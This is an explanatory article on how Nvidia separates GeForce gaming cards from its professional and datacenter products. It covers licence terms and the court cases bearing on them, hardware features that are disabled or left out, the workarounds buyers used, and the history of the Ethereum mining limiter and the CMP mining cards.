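Under the February 2025 agreement, which Nvidia was still publishing in June 2026, the software for GeForce and Titan cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", with no exception for mining. Nvidia had removed that exception by February 2023, the date of the text that Debian packaged with the 550 series. Ethereum had abandoned mining a few months earlier, so the change probably affected few miners. In July 2026, however, Nvidia's Singapore website still carried the original licence, including the exception.

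Two other terms in the agreement matter to cloud companies. One forbids users to "provide commercial hosting services with the SOFTWARE", as the original licence did. The other permits the GeForce driver only on GeForce or Titan cards "you own". Hosts often leave customers to install the driver on a rented server. Those customers accept Nvidia's terms but don't own the card, so they breach the terms even if the server is in an office. The host may never have accepted the terms, in which case Nvidia would have to argue that the host is responsible for its customers' breach.

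Hosts nevertheless rent out GeForce cards openly. In April 2026, Cloudzy's *ディープラーニング GPU サーバー* ("deep learning GPU server") advertised the RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 for training AI models, alongside Nvidia's A100 accelerator, at prices from about $506 a month. In June, GPUMart's *NVIDIA GPU Server* had a GeForce category and recommended its servers for machine learning. Nvidia could find these pages with a simple web search, so it has presumably either given permission, perhaps in private agreements, or decided that small hosts aren't worth pursuing. It can still change its mind, because under the driver licence a delay in enforcing a term doesn't waive it.

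Large cloud companies have the most to lose by breaking the clause, because they need a steady supply of accelerators from Nvidia. Endangering that supply to save money on gaming cards would be foolish, so the clause probably deters them, whether or not a court would uphold it.

### Whether a court would uphold it

No court appears to have ruled on the clause. The closest American precedent may be ProCD v. Zeidenberg, which a federal appeals court decided in 1996. ProCD sold a telephone directory on CD-ROM to consumers for about $150 and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and put the listings online for paying users, although the licence in the box forbade commercial use. The court enforced the licence and reasoned that ProCD would have to charge consumers more if it couldn't keep the two groups apart. Nvidia could make the same argument about gamers.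 But ProCD's terms came with the product, whereas Nvidia introduced its clause after many of the cards had been sold.

Even if the clause is a valid contract, Nvidia would rather win under copyright law. To recover damages for breach of contract, it would usually have to prove its losses, such as the profit on accelerators the host would otherwise have bought. In a copyright case, a court can award fixed damages without such proof, and Nvidia could more easily get an order to stop the use.

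Two decisions from 2010 by the federal appeals court that covers California, where Nvidia is based, point in different directions. In Vernor v. Autodesk, the court held that a software user is a licensee rather than the owner of a copy if the maker calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable restrictions on use. Nvidia does all three. American law gives the owner of a copy, but not a licensee, the right to make the further copies needed to run the program.

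In MDY v. Blizzard, the same court considered players who used a bot in the online game World of Warcraft, in breach of its terms. It held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term limits the scope of the licence and the breach involves one of the rights that copyright protects, such as copying. Nvidia's wording fits the first condition well, because the clause is about what the software "is not licensed for". The second is harder to meet. Playing a game copies it into the computer's memory, but the court held that this was not enough, because a software company could then turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. A host could argue that the driver makes the same copies in a data centre as it does at home, and that Nvidia really objects to the location. Nvidia would reply that it never licensed the installation at all.

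Owners of GeForce cards sometimes appeal instead to exhaustion, the principle that a seller's patent or copyright control over an item ends when it sells the item. In Impression Products v. Lexmark (2017), the US Supreme Court applied this principle to printer cartridges. Lexmark sold some cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them only once and to give the empties to no one but Lexmark. Impression Products refilled and resold the empties. The court held that Lexmark had used up its patent rights in each cartridge when it sold it, whatever the customer had agreed to. By the same reasoning, Nvidia couldn't use its patents on a GPU to stop the buyer from putting the card in a data centre. But the court left open whether a seller could sue the original customer for breach of contract. It also distinguished a sale from a licence, and it didn't decide what restrictions Nvidia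 can place on a driver that it licenses separately.

In Europe, people cite the 2012 case UsedSoft v. Oracle. UsedSoft resold licences for Oracle's database software, which customers downloaded. The EU's Court of Justice held that Oracle had in effect sold a copy when it charged a customer a fee for the right to use it with no time limit. Oracle therefore couldn't prevent the customer from reselling that copy, as long as the customer stopped using it. GeForce drivers are free to download, but a court might accept that the price of the card includes them.

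Even then, UsedSoft would mainly help someone who wanted to sell a card together with its driver, because the ruling is about resale and Nvidia's clause restricts use. EU law also allows a lawful acquirer to make the copies needed to use a program for its intended purpose, unless the contract specifically says otherwise. Nvidia would argue that its clause does say otherwise, and that it also defines the intended purpose. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a comparable restriction in 2002, when it allowed a software company to charge extra if a customer moved a program to a more powerful computer. However, that customer had the program only for a limited period, so the decision doesn't settle whether such a restriction is valid when the right to use the program is permanent.

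Courts may never rule clearly on the restriction. Since 2025 Nvidia has required most disputes to go to private arbitration, which sets no precedent, before a court can hear them, unless the user opts out by post within 30 days. A host that sued Nvidia over the driver would also automatically lose its licence to use it. It would be risking its business to establish a principle that its competitors could benefit from without taking the same risk.

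### AMD's terms

AMD doesn't seem to have copied the clause. Its main Linux driver for Radeon cards and most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, are open source, and open-source licences don't restrict what people use the software for. AMD's Windows driver has a proprietary licence, but nobody appears to have reported a data-centre ban in it, and AI servers seldom need Windows. A host can therefore run racks of Radeon cards on Linux without AMD's permission, if its customers' software works on them.

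## Features that consumer cards lack

A company might breach a driver licence without being caught, but it can't use memory that its cards don't have. Nvidia leaves some features out of a gaming card's chip. It builds others into the chip but disables them in the hardware, the firmware (the software stored on the card that starts and configures the chip) or the driver. Memory and coolers are part of the board around the chip, so Nvidia can vary them without designing a new chip.

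Switching off something that Nvidia has already built usually saves no money, unlike leaving it out, so the resulting card is a damaged good. The main exception is faulty chips. The RTX 5090 and the professional RTX PRO 6000 both use the GB202 chip, which has 192 blocks of cores. Nvidia enables 188 of them on the professional card and 170 on the gaming card, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. GB202 is very large, at 750 square millimetres, so many copies probably leave the factory with a few faulty blocks, and Nvidia can sell those as gaming cards instead of throwing them away. It may also switch off working blocks, but nobody outside the company can tell how many.

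### Slower arithmetic

Double precision, the 64-bit arithmetic that many simulations need, gives about 16 significant digits, compared with about seven for the usual 32-bit arithmetic. The extra digits matter because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Each block of the RTX 5090's chip has 128 cores for 32-bit arithmetic and only two for 64-bit, so double precision runs at 1/64 of the 32-bit speed, or about 1.6 TFLOPS. Nvidia says it includes those two only so that programs with 64-bit code work correctly.

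A scientist who bought the RTX PRO 6000 instead would gain very little double-precision speed, because Nvidia gives the same ratio of 1/64 for that card. The ratio was also 1/64 for gaming and professional cards on the top chip of the 2020 generation. SiSoftware's *nVidia Titan RTX / 2080Ti* gives a ratio of 1/32 for the 2018 generation, and the figures in Microway's *In-Depth Comparison of NVIDIA Quadro “Turing” GPU Accelerators* give the same ratio for that generation's professional cards. Only accelerators were much faster. The A100 of 2020 reached 9.7 TFLOPS in double precision, half its single-precision speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GA100 Scalar Processor Specs Sheet Released* (2020).

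Limiting double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic now saves space on the chip, since having few 64-bit cores leaves more room for the kinds that games use. In 2013, by contrast, the GeForce GTX 780 and the more expensive GTX Titan shared a chip with plenty of 64-bit cores, but Nvidia let the Titan run double precision at a third of its single-precision speed and held the GTX 780 to 1/24. AMD set a milder limit on its Radeon VII gaming card of 2019, which ran double precision at a quarter of single-precision speed, while an Instinct accelerator with the same chip ran it at half.

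A less obvious limit affects the running total that tensor cores keep as they add up products. The numbers they multiply often have 16 bits, and the total can have 16 or 32. A 16-bit total can be badly wrong, because the standard 16-bit format can't represent odd numbers above 2,048. If a layer adds up 4,096 products that each equal 1, the total stops at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down to 2,048. Training depends on many tiny corrections, so programmers normally keep the totals in 32 bits. In its account of the first tensor cores, Nvidia describes the combination of 16-bit inputs and 32-bit totals as being for training.

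Since 2018, Nvidia has halved the speed of 16-bit multiplication with 32-bit totals on its top gaming cards. The speeds below, in TFLOPS, come from Nvidia's architecture papers, except those for the RTX 2080 Ti, which come from the University of Tübingen's *Rtx 2080 ti*.

| Year | Gaming card | 16-bit totals | 32-bit totals | Dearer card with the same chip | 32-bit totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
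| 2018 | RTX 2080 Ti | 107.6 | 53.8 | Titan RTX | 130.5 |
| 2020 | RTX 3090 | 142 | 71 | RTX A6000 | 154.8 |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 165.2 | RTX 6000 Ada | 364 |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 | 419 | 209.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 |

The dearer cards do 32-bit totals as fast as 16-bit ones. In the newest pair, the professional card is 2.4 times as fast as the gaming card at this work. Its extra blocks and higher clock speed account for a factor of only about 1.2, and the restriction for the other 2:

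$$\frac{503.8}{209.5} \approx \frac{188}{170} \times \frac{2617}{2407} \times 2 \approx 2.4$$

The chip is the same, so Nvidia must be disabling something, although the company doesn't explain how. This is the clearest case of a damaged good among the differences between these cards. It affects gamers very little, because games run neural networks but don't train them.

The restriction does not apply to 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's latest tensor cores accept. For these, the RTX 5090 computes 32-bit totals at full speed, reaching 1,676 TFLOPS against 2,015 for the professional card. Companies often compress a finished model to 4 bits before they run it, so the restriction mostly affects those that train models.

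### Memory

The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32GB of memory, and the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card, has 96GB. Both connect the memory to the graphics processor through 16 channels and read it at 1,792GB per second. The gaming card has one 2GB memory chip on each channel, and the professional card has two 3GB chips. The extra 64GB costs money, but Nvidia also decides how much memory a GeForce gaming card may have, so a card builder such as MSI can't offer a 64GB version even to customers willing to pay for it. The top professional card now has three times as much memory as the top gaming card, up from twice as much in the 2020 and 2022 generations, when the two had 48GB and 24GB.

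Whether a model fits in 32GB depends first on its weights, each of which takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 14GB | 7GB | 3.5GB |
| 32 billion weights | 64GB | 32GB | 16GB |
| 70 billion weights | 140GB | 70GB | 35GB |

A model with 7 billion weights therefore fits easily at 16 bits. In the Network World article *Can Nvidia's GeForce gaming GPU really be repurposed for AI computing?*, Patrizio (2026) says such a model needs 80GB, which is almost six times too high for the weights. A model with 32 billion weights fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, but at 8 bits the weights alone would fill the card. A model with 70 billion weights doesn't quite fit even at 4 bits, whereas the professional card can hold it at 8 bits.

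The weights aren't all that a model needs. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they save some intermediate results for every token so that they don't have to calculate them again. For a model with $L$ layers that saves two lists of $d$ numbers per layer, at $b$ bytes per number, each token takes up

$$2 \times L \times d \times b$$

bytes. A typical older model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes each, that comes to about half a megabyte per token. A text of 32,000 tokens, roughly a short book, needs about 17GB. Together with the 14GB of weights, it nearly fills an RTX 5090. Newer models often make the lists four times shorter, and the same card can then hold about 130,000 tokens. But a company that serves many customers at once has to store a separate set of results for each conversation, so it runs out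 much sooner than someone with a single chatbot at home.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common method keeps 16 bytes for each weight: two for the weight, two for its latest correction, four for a more precise copy and eight for two running averages of past corrections. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 112GB, more than even the RTX PRO 6000 has. At most, 32GB is enough to train 2 billion weights and 96GB is enough for 6 billion. Intermediate results also take up memory, so the practical limits are lower. Many small firms and researchers get around this by freezing a finished model and training only a small addition to it. For a model with 7 billion weights, this usually fits on a gaming card.

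A bit stored in memory occasionally flips, for example when a particle from space hits the chip. A card with error correction stores extra bits that it uses to find and repair these errors. A wrong bit in a game may spoil one pixel for a sixtieth of a second, but it can ruin a simulation that has been running for a week. The market analyst Jon Peddie told Patrizio that the RTX 5090 is a cheap way to train small models for people who don't care about error correction.

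Gaming cards have some protection against memory errors. With the RTX 3090, Nvidia introduced a check that detects errors in data moving between the memory and the chip and resends the data. Nvidia presented it as a way to help gamers who run their memory faster than its rated speed, and it can't repair a bit that flips while stored in memory. Nvidia's driver later let RTX 4090 owners turn on full error correction, and the GDDR7 memory standard, which the RTX 5090 uses, includes some correction inside each memory chip. Error correction is now probably one of the weaker reasons to buy a professional card.

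### Moving data between cards

Graphics cards that run an AI model together have to exchange results. The slots in a computer allow one card to write directly to another's memory. Without this direct transfer, the data has to go through the computer's main memory.

In the Nvidia forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, owners of paired RTX 4090s reported that some direct transfers between the cards froze and others delivered only zeros, although the driver listed the feature as available. Direct transfer worked on the professional RTX 6000 Ada, which has the same chip. Nvidia eventually answered that the RTX 4090 doesn't support direct transfer and that a later driver would report this correctly. A reply in Nvidia's name in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs* said the RTX 50 series doesn't support it either and pointed to professional and data-centre GPUs.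 Neither answer included a reason.

The effect depends on the work. In *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*, a user with several RTX 4090s measured only about 2GB per second between cards when direct transfer was off. Suppose two cards each hold a copy of a model with one billion weights and train it together. After every step they have to exchange about 2GB of corrections, which would take a second at that speed. The slots on those cards can carry up to 32GB per second in each direction, so direct transfer could cut this to less than a tenth of a second. (The user's machine may have had other problems, and a better one would lose less.)

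Cards that only run a finished model exchange much less data than cards that train one. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* used a modified driver to restore direct transfer between two RTX 5090s, then ran a language model with direct transfer on and off. The model ran 2.7% faster with it on, but each setting was tested only once, so the gain might be chance.

AMD doesn't seem to block direct data transfer between its gaming cards. *Two AMD 7900XTX GPUs in a Tinygrad-Based Training Workstation* (2025) describes a machine in which two Radeon cards exchange data directly, although the first attempts produced errors.

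NVLink is a separate, faster connection that Nvidia designed for its own GPUs. In 2020 the RTX 3090 and the professional RTX A6000 both had a version that could carry 112.5GB per second between two cards, counting both directions. The A100 accelerator had 600GB per second. Nvidia dropped NVLink from the next generation of gaming cards and the matching professional cards, and neither the RTX 5090 nor the RTX PRO 6000 has it. Like the 64-bit cores, NVLink takes up space on the chip, so leaving it out saves money. Nvidia had promoted it to gamers as a way to render one game with two cards, but few games still supported that by then. After the change, anyone who wanted fast links between GPUs had to buy accelerators.

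### Sharing a card and cooling it

A hosting company may want to rent one GPU to several customers. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides the chip and its memory into isolated parts, so that one customer's work can't slow down another's. The RTX PRO 6000 can work as one GPU with 96GB of memory, two with 48GB each or four with 24GB each. The RTX 5090 uses the same chip, but Nvidia doesn't offer the feature on it, so presumably Nvidia is disabling something here too. In the 2020 generation, Nvidia listed the feature for only two accelerators, the A100 and A30. It has since added the feature to professional cards but not to gaming cards.

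The inability to partition a consumer card is a minor drawback, because a host can give each customer a whole card. An RTX PRO 6000 costs $12,000 to $15,000, so a quarter of one, with 24GB of memory, costs $3,000 to $3,750. An RTX 5090 costs $5,000, but it has 32GB and is much faster than a quarter of the professional card.

Coolers cause more trouble in servers. Server accelerators often have no fans of their own, because the server's fans push air through them. An RTX 5090 has its own fans and can draw 575 watts, and many versions are three or more slots wide, so eight of them don't fit in an ordinary server. The professional card comes in a 600-watt version and a 300-watt version called Max-Q, which reaches 87% of the 600-watt version's tensor speed. Eight Max-Q cards draw 2,400 watts, compared with 4,600 for eight RTX 5090s. Nvidia doesn't have to disable anything to create this difference,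 because most gamers would choose a large, quiet cooler anyway, and that kind of cooler is awkward in a data centre.

### The RTX 5090 against the RTX PRO 6000

In September 2026, Patrizio put the price of an RTX 5090 at about $5,000 and that of the professional card at $12,000 to $15,000, and called the gaming card a bargain. Whether it is one depends on what the buyer needs most:

| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 |
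|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit speed | 104.8 TFLOPS | 126 TFLOPS |
| Price per TFLOPS | $48 | $95–119 |
| Tensor speed, 32-bit totals | 209.5 TFLOPS | 503.8 TFLOPS |
| Price per tensor TFLOPS | $24 | $24–30 |
| Memory | 32GB | 96GB |
| Price per gigabyte | $156 | $125–156 |

The gaming card costs half as much or less per unit of ordinary speed, which is what Patrizio compared. However, most neural network computation runs on tensor cores, and for training with 32-bit totals the restriction removes nearly all of the price advantage. The gaming card has no price advantage per gigabyte of memory and may even cost more.

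Limited memory is a stronger barrier than slow tensor cores, which lengthen a training run but don't prevent it. If a model doesn't fit in memory, the owner has to compress it, split it over several cards or keep part of it in the computer's much slower main memory.

These figures depend on the price of the RTX 5090. At its launch price of $1,999, it cost $62 per gigabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* put the cheapest air-cooled cards at three times the launch price or more, which is at least $187 per gigabyte. Schilling reported in *GeForce RTX 5090* that German prices were falling again. If the professional card costs $12,000, the gaming card is cheaper per gigabyte only if it costs less than $4,000.

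One reason a company might still pay $5,000 for an RTX 5090 is the speed of its memory. To produce each token, a card normally has to read all the model's weights, so one that reads 1,792GB per second can produce at most about 128 tokens per second in one conversation with a 14GB model. The professional card has the same limit. But three RTX 5090s cost $15,000, about as much as one professional card at the top of its price range, and have the same 96GB of memory in total. Each can hold its own copy of the model, so together they can serve about three times as many conversations at that speed, though they use nearly three times as much electricity. This makes them a good deal for small models, which fits Peddie's view that the cards may suit a company's own systems but not a large cloud provider that has to run everything.

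### How buyers responded

From late 2023, workshops in China took RTX 4090s apart and fitted the chips to slimmer boards with coolers that suit servers. Others sold RTX 4090s with 48GB of memory instead of 24GB, and RTX 2080 Tis with 22GB instead of 11GB. Nvidia's own professional cards combined the same chips with more memory, so the chips could support it. The work takes skill and special equipment, and the buyer loses the warranty, but a workshop can spread the costs over thousands of cards. It isn't clear whether anyone has modified RTX 5090s in large numbers. In September 2026 the Hong Kong outlet HKEPC said, in a post that GamesRadar+ reproduced, that Chinese companies were buying up RTX 5090s and assembling them into AI workstations for sale. A workstation has more room than a server, so its builder can keep the original cooler.

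The kernel part of Nvidia's Linux driver is open source, so the developers of tinygrad, a free AI programming framework, were able to release a modified version in 2024 that restored direct transfer on the RTX 4090. One user in the thread about paired RTX 4090s had switched to it after Nvidia's own driver started showing the feature as disabled. Nvidia's block on direct transfer lasted less than two years for anyone willing to install an unofficial driver. Large companies may be unwilling, because Nvidia won't support the modified driver and an update could break it.

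The limit on 32-bit totals has remained for four generations, and no public driver seems to remove it. If Nvidia sets it in the firmware, owners can't edit it as they can a driver, because the card checks the firmware for Nvidia's digital signature. If Nvidia sets it permanently in the chip, software can't change it at all. Software can't enable the missing 64-bit cores or NVLink either, because the cards don't have the circuits for them.

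Companies that run small, compressed models need almost none of these features. They mainly need fast memory and fast low-precision arithmetic, which games need too.

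## The cryptocurrency mining limiter

Miners needed hardly anything from a card except fast memory, which was even less than companies that run small AI models needed. Nvidia therefore couldn't discourage them by removing a feature without also making the card worse at games. In February 2021, it instead introduced a gaming card that kept its fast memory but slowed down when it detected Ethereum mining.

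### Why Ethereum mining depended on memory

In Ethereum's mining algorithm, Ethash, each guess depended on a large table of random-looking data that miners had to keep in their graphics cards' memory. According to Ethereum's specification, the table started at about 1GB and grew by about 8MB every 30,000 batches of transactions, or roughly every five days. By early 2021 it was about 4.4GB.

For each guess, the card went through four steps:

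1. It scrambled the guess together with a summary of the transactions into 64 bytes, and wrote these out twice to fill a 128-byte working area.
2. It calculated a row number from the working area, read the 128 bytes in that row of the table, and blended them into the working area.
3. It repeated step 2 until it had read 64 rows.
4. It compressed the working area to 32 bytes, scrambled them with the result of step 1, and checked whether the outcome fell below the target.

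Each row number depended on what the card had just read, so the card couldn't fetch the rows in advance. A processor can often avoid slow memory reads by keeping data in a small, fast cache on the chip, but *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021) points out that Ethash's table was too big for a cache. The arithmetic between reads took very little time, and a GPU could work on thousands of guesses at once, so its mining speed was limited by how fast its memory could deliver data.

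One guess needed 64 × 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes, so the most a card could manage was about

$$\text{guesses per second} = \frac{\text{bytes read per second}}{8{,}192}$$

The RTX 3060 reads 360GB per second, which gives 44 million guesses per second (44 MH/s). Miners usually ran the memory faster than its rated speed, so they could do slightly better.

A miner could in principle avoid storing the big table, because anyone can calculate any of its rows from a much smaller table, which was about 68MB in early 2021. This let ordinary computers check a winning guess. But calculating each row takes 512 reads from the small table, so a single guess would have needed 32,768 reads and moved 256 times as much data as using the big table.

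Ethereum's developers designed Ethash this way to keep out specialised mining chips, which had already driven GPUs out of Bitcoin mining. *EIP-1057*, an Ethereum proposal to replace Ethash, estimated that a specialised chip could be about 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary hardware at Bitcoin's algorithm but only about twice as efficient at Ethash. Some companies built such chips anyway, and the proposal put the chips' share of Ethereum mining at up to 40%. GPUs remained competitive, so miners were still buying them in 2021.

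The same design made Ethash easy to recognise. A card mining Ethereum spends all day reading 128 bytes at a time from random places in a table of several gigabytes, and does almost no arithmetic. Games are more likely to read neighbouring pieces of a texture and do a lot of calculation between reads. Miners couldn't easily hide the pattern among other reads, because each extra read would have used memory bandwidth they needed for guesses.

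### What Nvidia said about the limiter

Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale. In the company blog post *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) wrote that the card's drivers would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%.

In *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, Smith and Cutress (2021) doubted that a limiter in the driver would last. Miners had a lot of money at stake and needed to crack only one version, which they could then use on every RTX 3060. Bryan Del Rizzo, who ran public relations for GeForce, replied to Smith that the limiter was more than a driver feature. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes Del Rizzo's claim that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the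 chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing it. In such a handshake, each part checks that the others are genuine. An edited driver would presumably fail the check, and the card would stay at half speed.

Nvidia never disclosed which attributes the limiter looked for, how its three parts checked each other, or how often it misidentified other programs as miners. It also didn't explain how the limiter slowed the card. Smith and Cutress wondered whether the driver would lower the card's clock speed or block half of its hardware.

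Secrecy probably made the limiter harder to defeat, but buyers could not tell whether their own software might trigger it. Billy Tallis, commenting under the article by Smith and Cutress, compared the limiter to an antivirus program because it had to identify a program's purpose. Tallis expected it to restrict software other than miners, but thought Nvidia would get away with this because relatively few programs used GPUs for general computing. That was a fair guess in 2021. None of the reports on the limiter seems to describe a scientist or AI developer whose work it slowed down.

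### How long it held

At first the limiter worked as Nvidia had said it would. Notebookcheck reported that it held the RTX 3060 to 25 MH/s, although the card could otherwise reach 45 to 50.

About three weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit by giving developers a test driver, version 470.05. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* says this driver lacked the complete code for slowing Ethereum mining. Two German websites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that the card now mined at full speed. The handshake didn't prevent this, presumably because it could confirm only that a driver came from Nvidia, and this one did. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were still available elsewhere. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that a later driver, 466.27, restored the limit, though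 miners who already had the faulty version had an obvious reason not to update.

In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. These models had gone on sale in 2020 without it, so Nvidia had its partners print "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the boxes of the new ones, as Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards that people had already bought stayed at full speed, and Nvidia couldn't have slowed them because their owners could keep the old driver. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090, the fastest mining card in the series at about 120 MH/s.

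The new cards had a revised limiter, and two models in 2022 had a third version. Nvidia put the same label on all of them, and its announcement in May didn't mention any change to the technology, according to HEXUS's *Nvidia announces GeForce RTX 30 series LHR graphics cards*. The hash rates below are for carefully tuned cards after miners had defeated the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reproduces them from the mining company NiceHash.

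| Limiter | Cards | Share of full speed recovered | Hash rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 or 2 | RTX 3060 | 100% | 50 MH/s |
| Version 2 | RTX 3060 Ti and 3070 | 100% | 60 MH/s |
| Version 2 | RTX 3070 Ti | 100% | 81 MH/s |
| Version 2 | RTX 3080 (10GB) | 100% | 98 MH/s |
| Version 2 | RTX 3080 Ti | 100% | 120 MH/s |
| Version 3 | RTX 3050 | 90% | 30 MH/s |
| Version 3 | RTX 3080 (12GB) | 90% | 104 MH/s |

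Miners took a year to get that far. The first big step came in August 2021, when a program called NBMiner recovered about 70% of full speed. RedShark News' *Crypto miners bypass Nvidia Lite Hash Rate limiters* reports that the RTX 3060 Ti ran at 60 MH/s without the limiter, 30 with it and 41 with NBMiner. Miners could also use a card's full capacity by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time, but only part of that work earned Ethereum.

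For the next nine months, nobody publicly achieved much higher speeds when mining Ethereum alone. During that time, one program that promised to restore full speed turned out to be malware, and the hacking group Lapsus$, which had broken into Nvidia, threatened to publish a way around the limiter unless the company met its demands.

NiceHash released software in May 2022 that restored full speed on most cards. Cibean, in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, reports that an RTX 3080 Ti went from about 80 MH/s to more than 110, and ForkLog's *Nvidia mining limiter bypassed on GPUs using a utility* puts the new figure at nearly 117. The starting figure of 80 is about 68% of 117, so it probably already included the earlier partial recovery. A card under the full limit would have reached closer to 60. At first the software ran only on Windows, although most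 professional miners were thought to use Linux. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* also mentions a couple of RTX 3060 owners who saw no improvement. The 90% recovery on the third version followed soon afterwards.

### Cards that could only mine

Nvidia still wanted to sell to miners. On the day it announced the limiter, it also announced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a line of cards with no display outputs. Wuebbling wrote that miners could pack these cards more densely, and that selling them wouldn't reduce the supply of GeForce cards because the CMP chips didn't meet GeForce standards.

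Nvidia had made mining-only cards before. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) dates the first to June 2017. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, Nvidia's senior managers wanted that earlier line to capture demand from miners while protecting the supply of cards for gamers.

The specifications in the table come from Smith and Cutress and from Xing. Nvidia didn't publish prices, so the table uses the midpoints of Xing's rough market price ranges for 2021.

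| Card | Hash rate | Power | MH/s per watt | Price | Price per MH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 30HX | 26 MH/s | 125 W | 0.21 | $750 | $29 |
| CMP 40HX | 36 MH/s | 185 W | 0.19 | $650 | $18 |
| CMP 50HX | 45 MH/s | 250 W | 0.18 | $800 | $18 |
| CMP 90HX | 86 MH/s | 320 W | 0.27 | $1,550 | $18 |
| CMP 170HX | 164 MH/s | 250 W | 0.66 | $4,500 | $27 |

Most of these were poor mining cards. An unrestricted RTX 3080 reached 98 MH/s on 224 watts, or 0.44 MH/s per watt, and an RTX 3060 Ti reached 0.50 MH/s per watt. The comparison is a bit unfair, because Nvidia gave the maximum rated power for the CMP cards, while the GeForce figures came from a mining website and probably reflect cards that miners had tuned to save electricity. But Smith and Cutress calculated that the 90HX made financial sense only at around $600, and miners paid more than twice that.

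Nvidia's claim about supply is plausible. The 50HX performed much like an RTX 2080 Ti from 2018, which suggests that it used a chip from that older generation. The 170HX shared its chip design with the A100 accelerator but had only 70 blocks of cores enabled, compared with 108 in the A100. Nvidia may therefore have been selling chips that were too faulty for data centres. However, all these cards needed memory chips and circuit boards when both were scarce.

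Resale was a bigger problem for miners than efficiency, because gamers would not buy CMP cards once mining became unprofitable. This suited Nvidia, though it deprived gamers of a source of cheap used cards. Used cards had flooded the market after the 2017 mining boom collapsed, and Smith and Cutress expected the company to be eager to avoid a repeat.

Sales of CMP cards started well and then collapsed. They brought in $155 million in the quarter that ended in early May 2021 and $266 million in the next one, according to Xing and NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. Nvidia had forecast $400 million for the second quarter. On the earnings call, the company blamed the shortfall on "reduced mining profitability", according to Statement Dog's transcript, *輝達 (NVDA) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Sales then fell to $105 million and finally to $24 million in the quarter to January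 2022. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* reports a total of $550 million for the year. That was about 2% of the company's revenue, compared with $12.5 billion from gaming.

Miners were still buying some GeForce cards in those months, though nobody knows how many, so falling profits can't fully explain the collapse in CMP sales. The CMP cards' poor resale value probably contributed.

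Xing estimates that Nvidia sold between 460,000 and 640,000 CMP cards that year, based on a guess about how sales divided between the models. The estimate is probably too low, because Xing divided Nvidia's revenue by market prices and Nvidia would have received less than that for each card.

Xing writes that the cards became typical electronic waste when Ethereum mining ended. Nvidia had also restricted their general computing, which kept AI buyers from using a $4,500 card with an A100 chip in place of a real A100. Xing tested software changes that partly bypassed this restriction on a 170HX. Its speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose to more than 15 times the restricted level, and some language models ran more than three times as fast. The card is still of limited use for AI because it has only 8GB of memory and a very slow connection to the rest of the computer.

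### AMD's refusal

AMD said in March 2021 that it would not follow Nvidia in limiting mining. "We will not be blocking any workload, not just mining for that matter," the product manager Nish Neelalojanan said in PC Gamer's *AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency mining*.

AMD had less need for a limiter. Its gaming cards of that generation had a fairly narrow connection to memory and made up for this with an unusually large cache. The cache worked well for games, which often reuse data, but was nearly useless for Ethash. On AMD's fastest cards it held 128MB, or about 3% of the table, so about 97% of reads still went to main memory. These cards read 512GB per second, which allows about 62 MH/s, and PC Gamer gives their actual hash rate as 58 to 64 MH/s. The RTX 3080, which competed with them for gamers, was more than 50% faster at mining.

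PC Gamer also questioned whether AMD could have built an effective limiter, because AMD's Linux drivers are open source. A miner could remove the limiter from such a driver and share the modified driver. AMD could have put the limiter in the chip or the firmware instead, but it would have had to design that before selling the cards.

AMD therefore gave up little by making its promise, which made it look more respectful of its customers than Nvidia. The promise didn't help gamers who wanted a Radeon card, because miners bought those too. Even a card that mined slowly earned them money.

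### Whether the limiter succeeded

Nvidia said the limiter was meant to get GeForce cards to gamers, but there is little evidence on whether it did. Nvidia reported that more than 80% of the RTX 30 gaming cards it shipped between May and July 2021 had the limiter. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* says this suggests that most of them went to gamers. But the figure doesn't show who bought the cards, and miners could buy limited ones too. Nvidia also admitted that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand.

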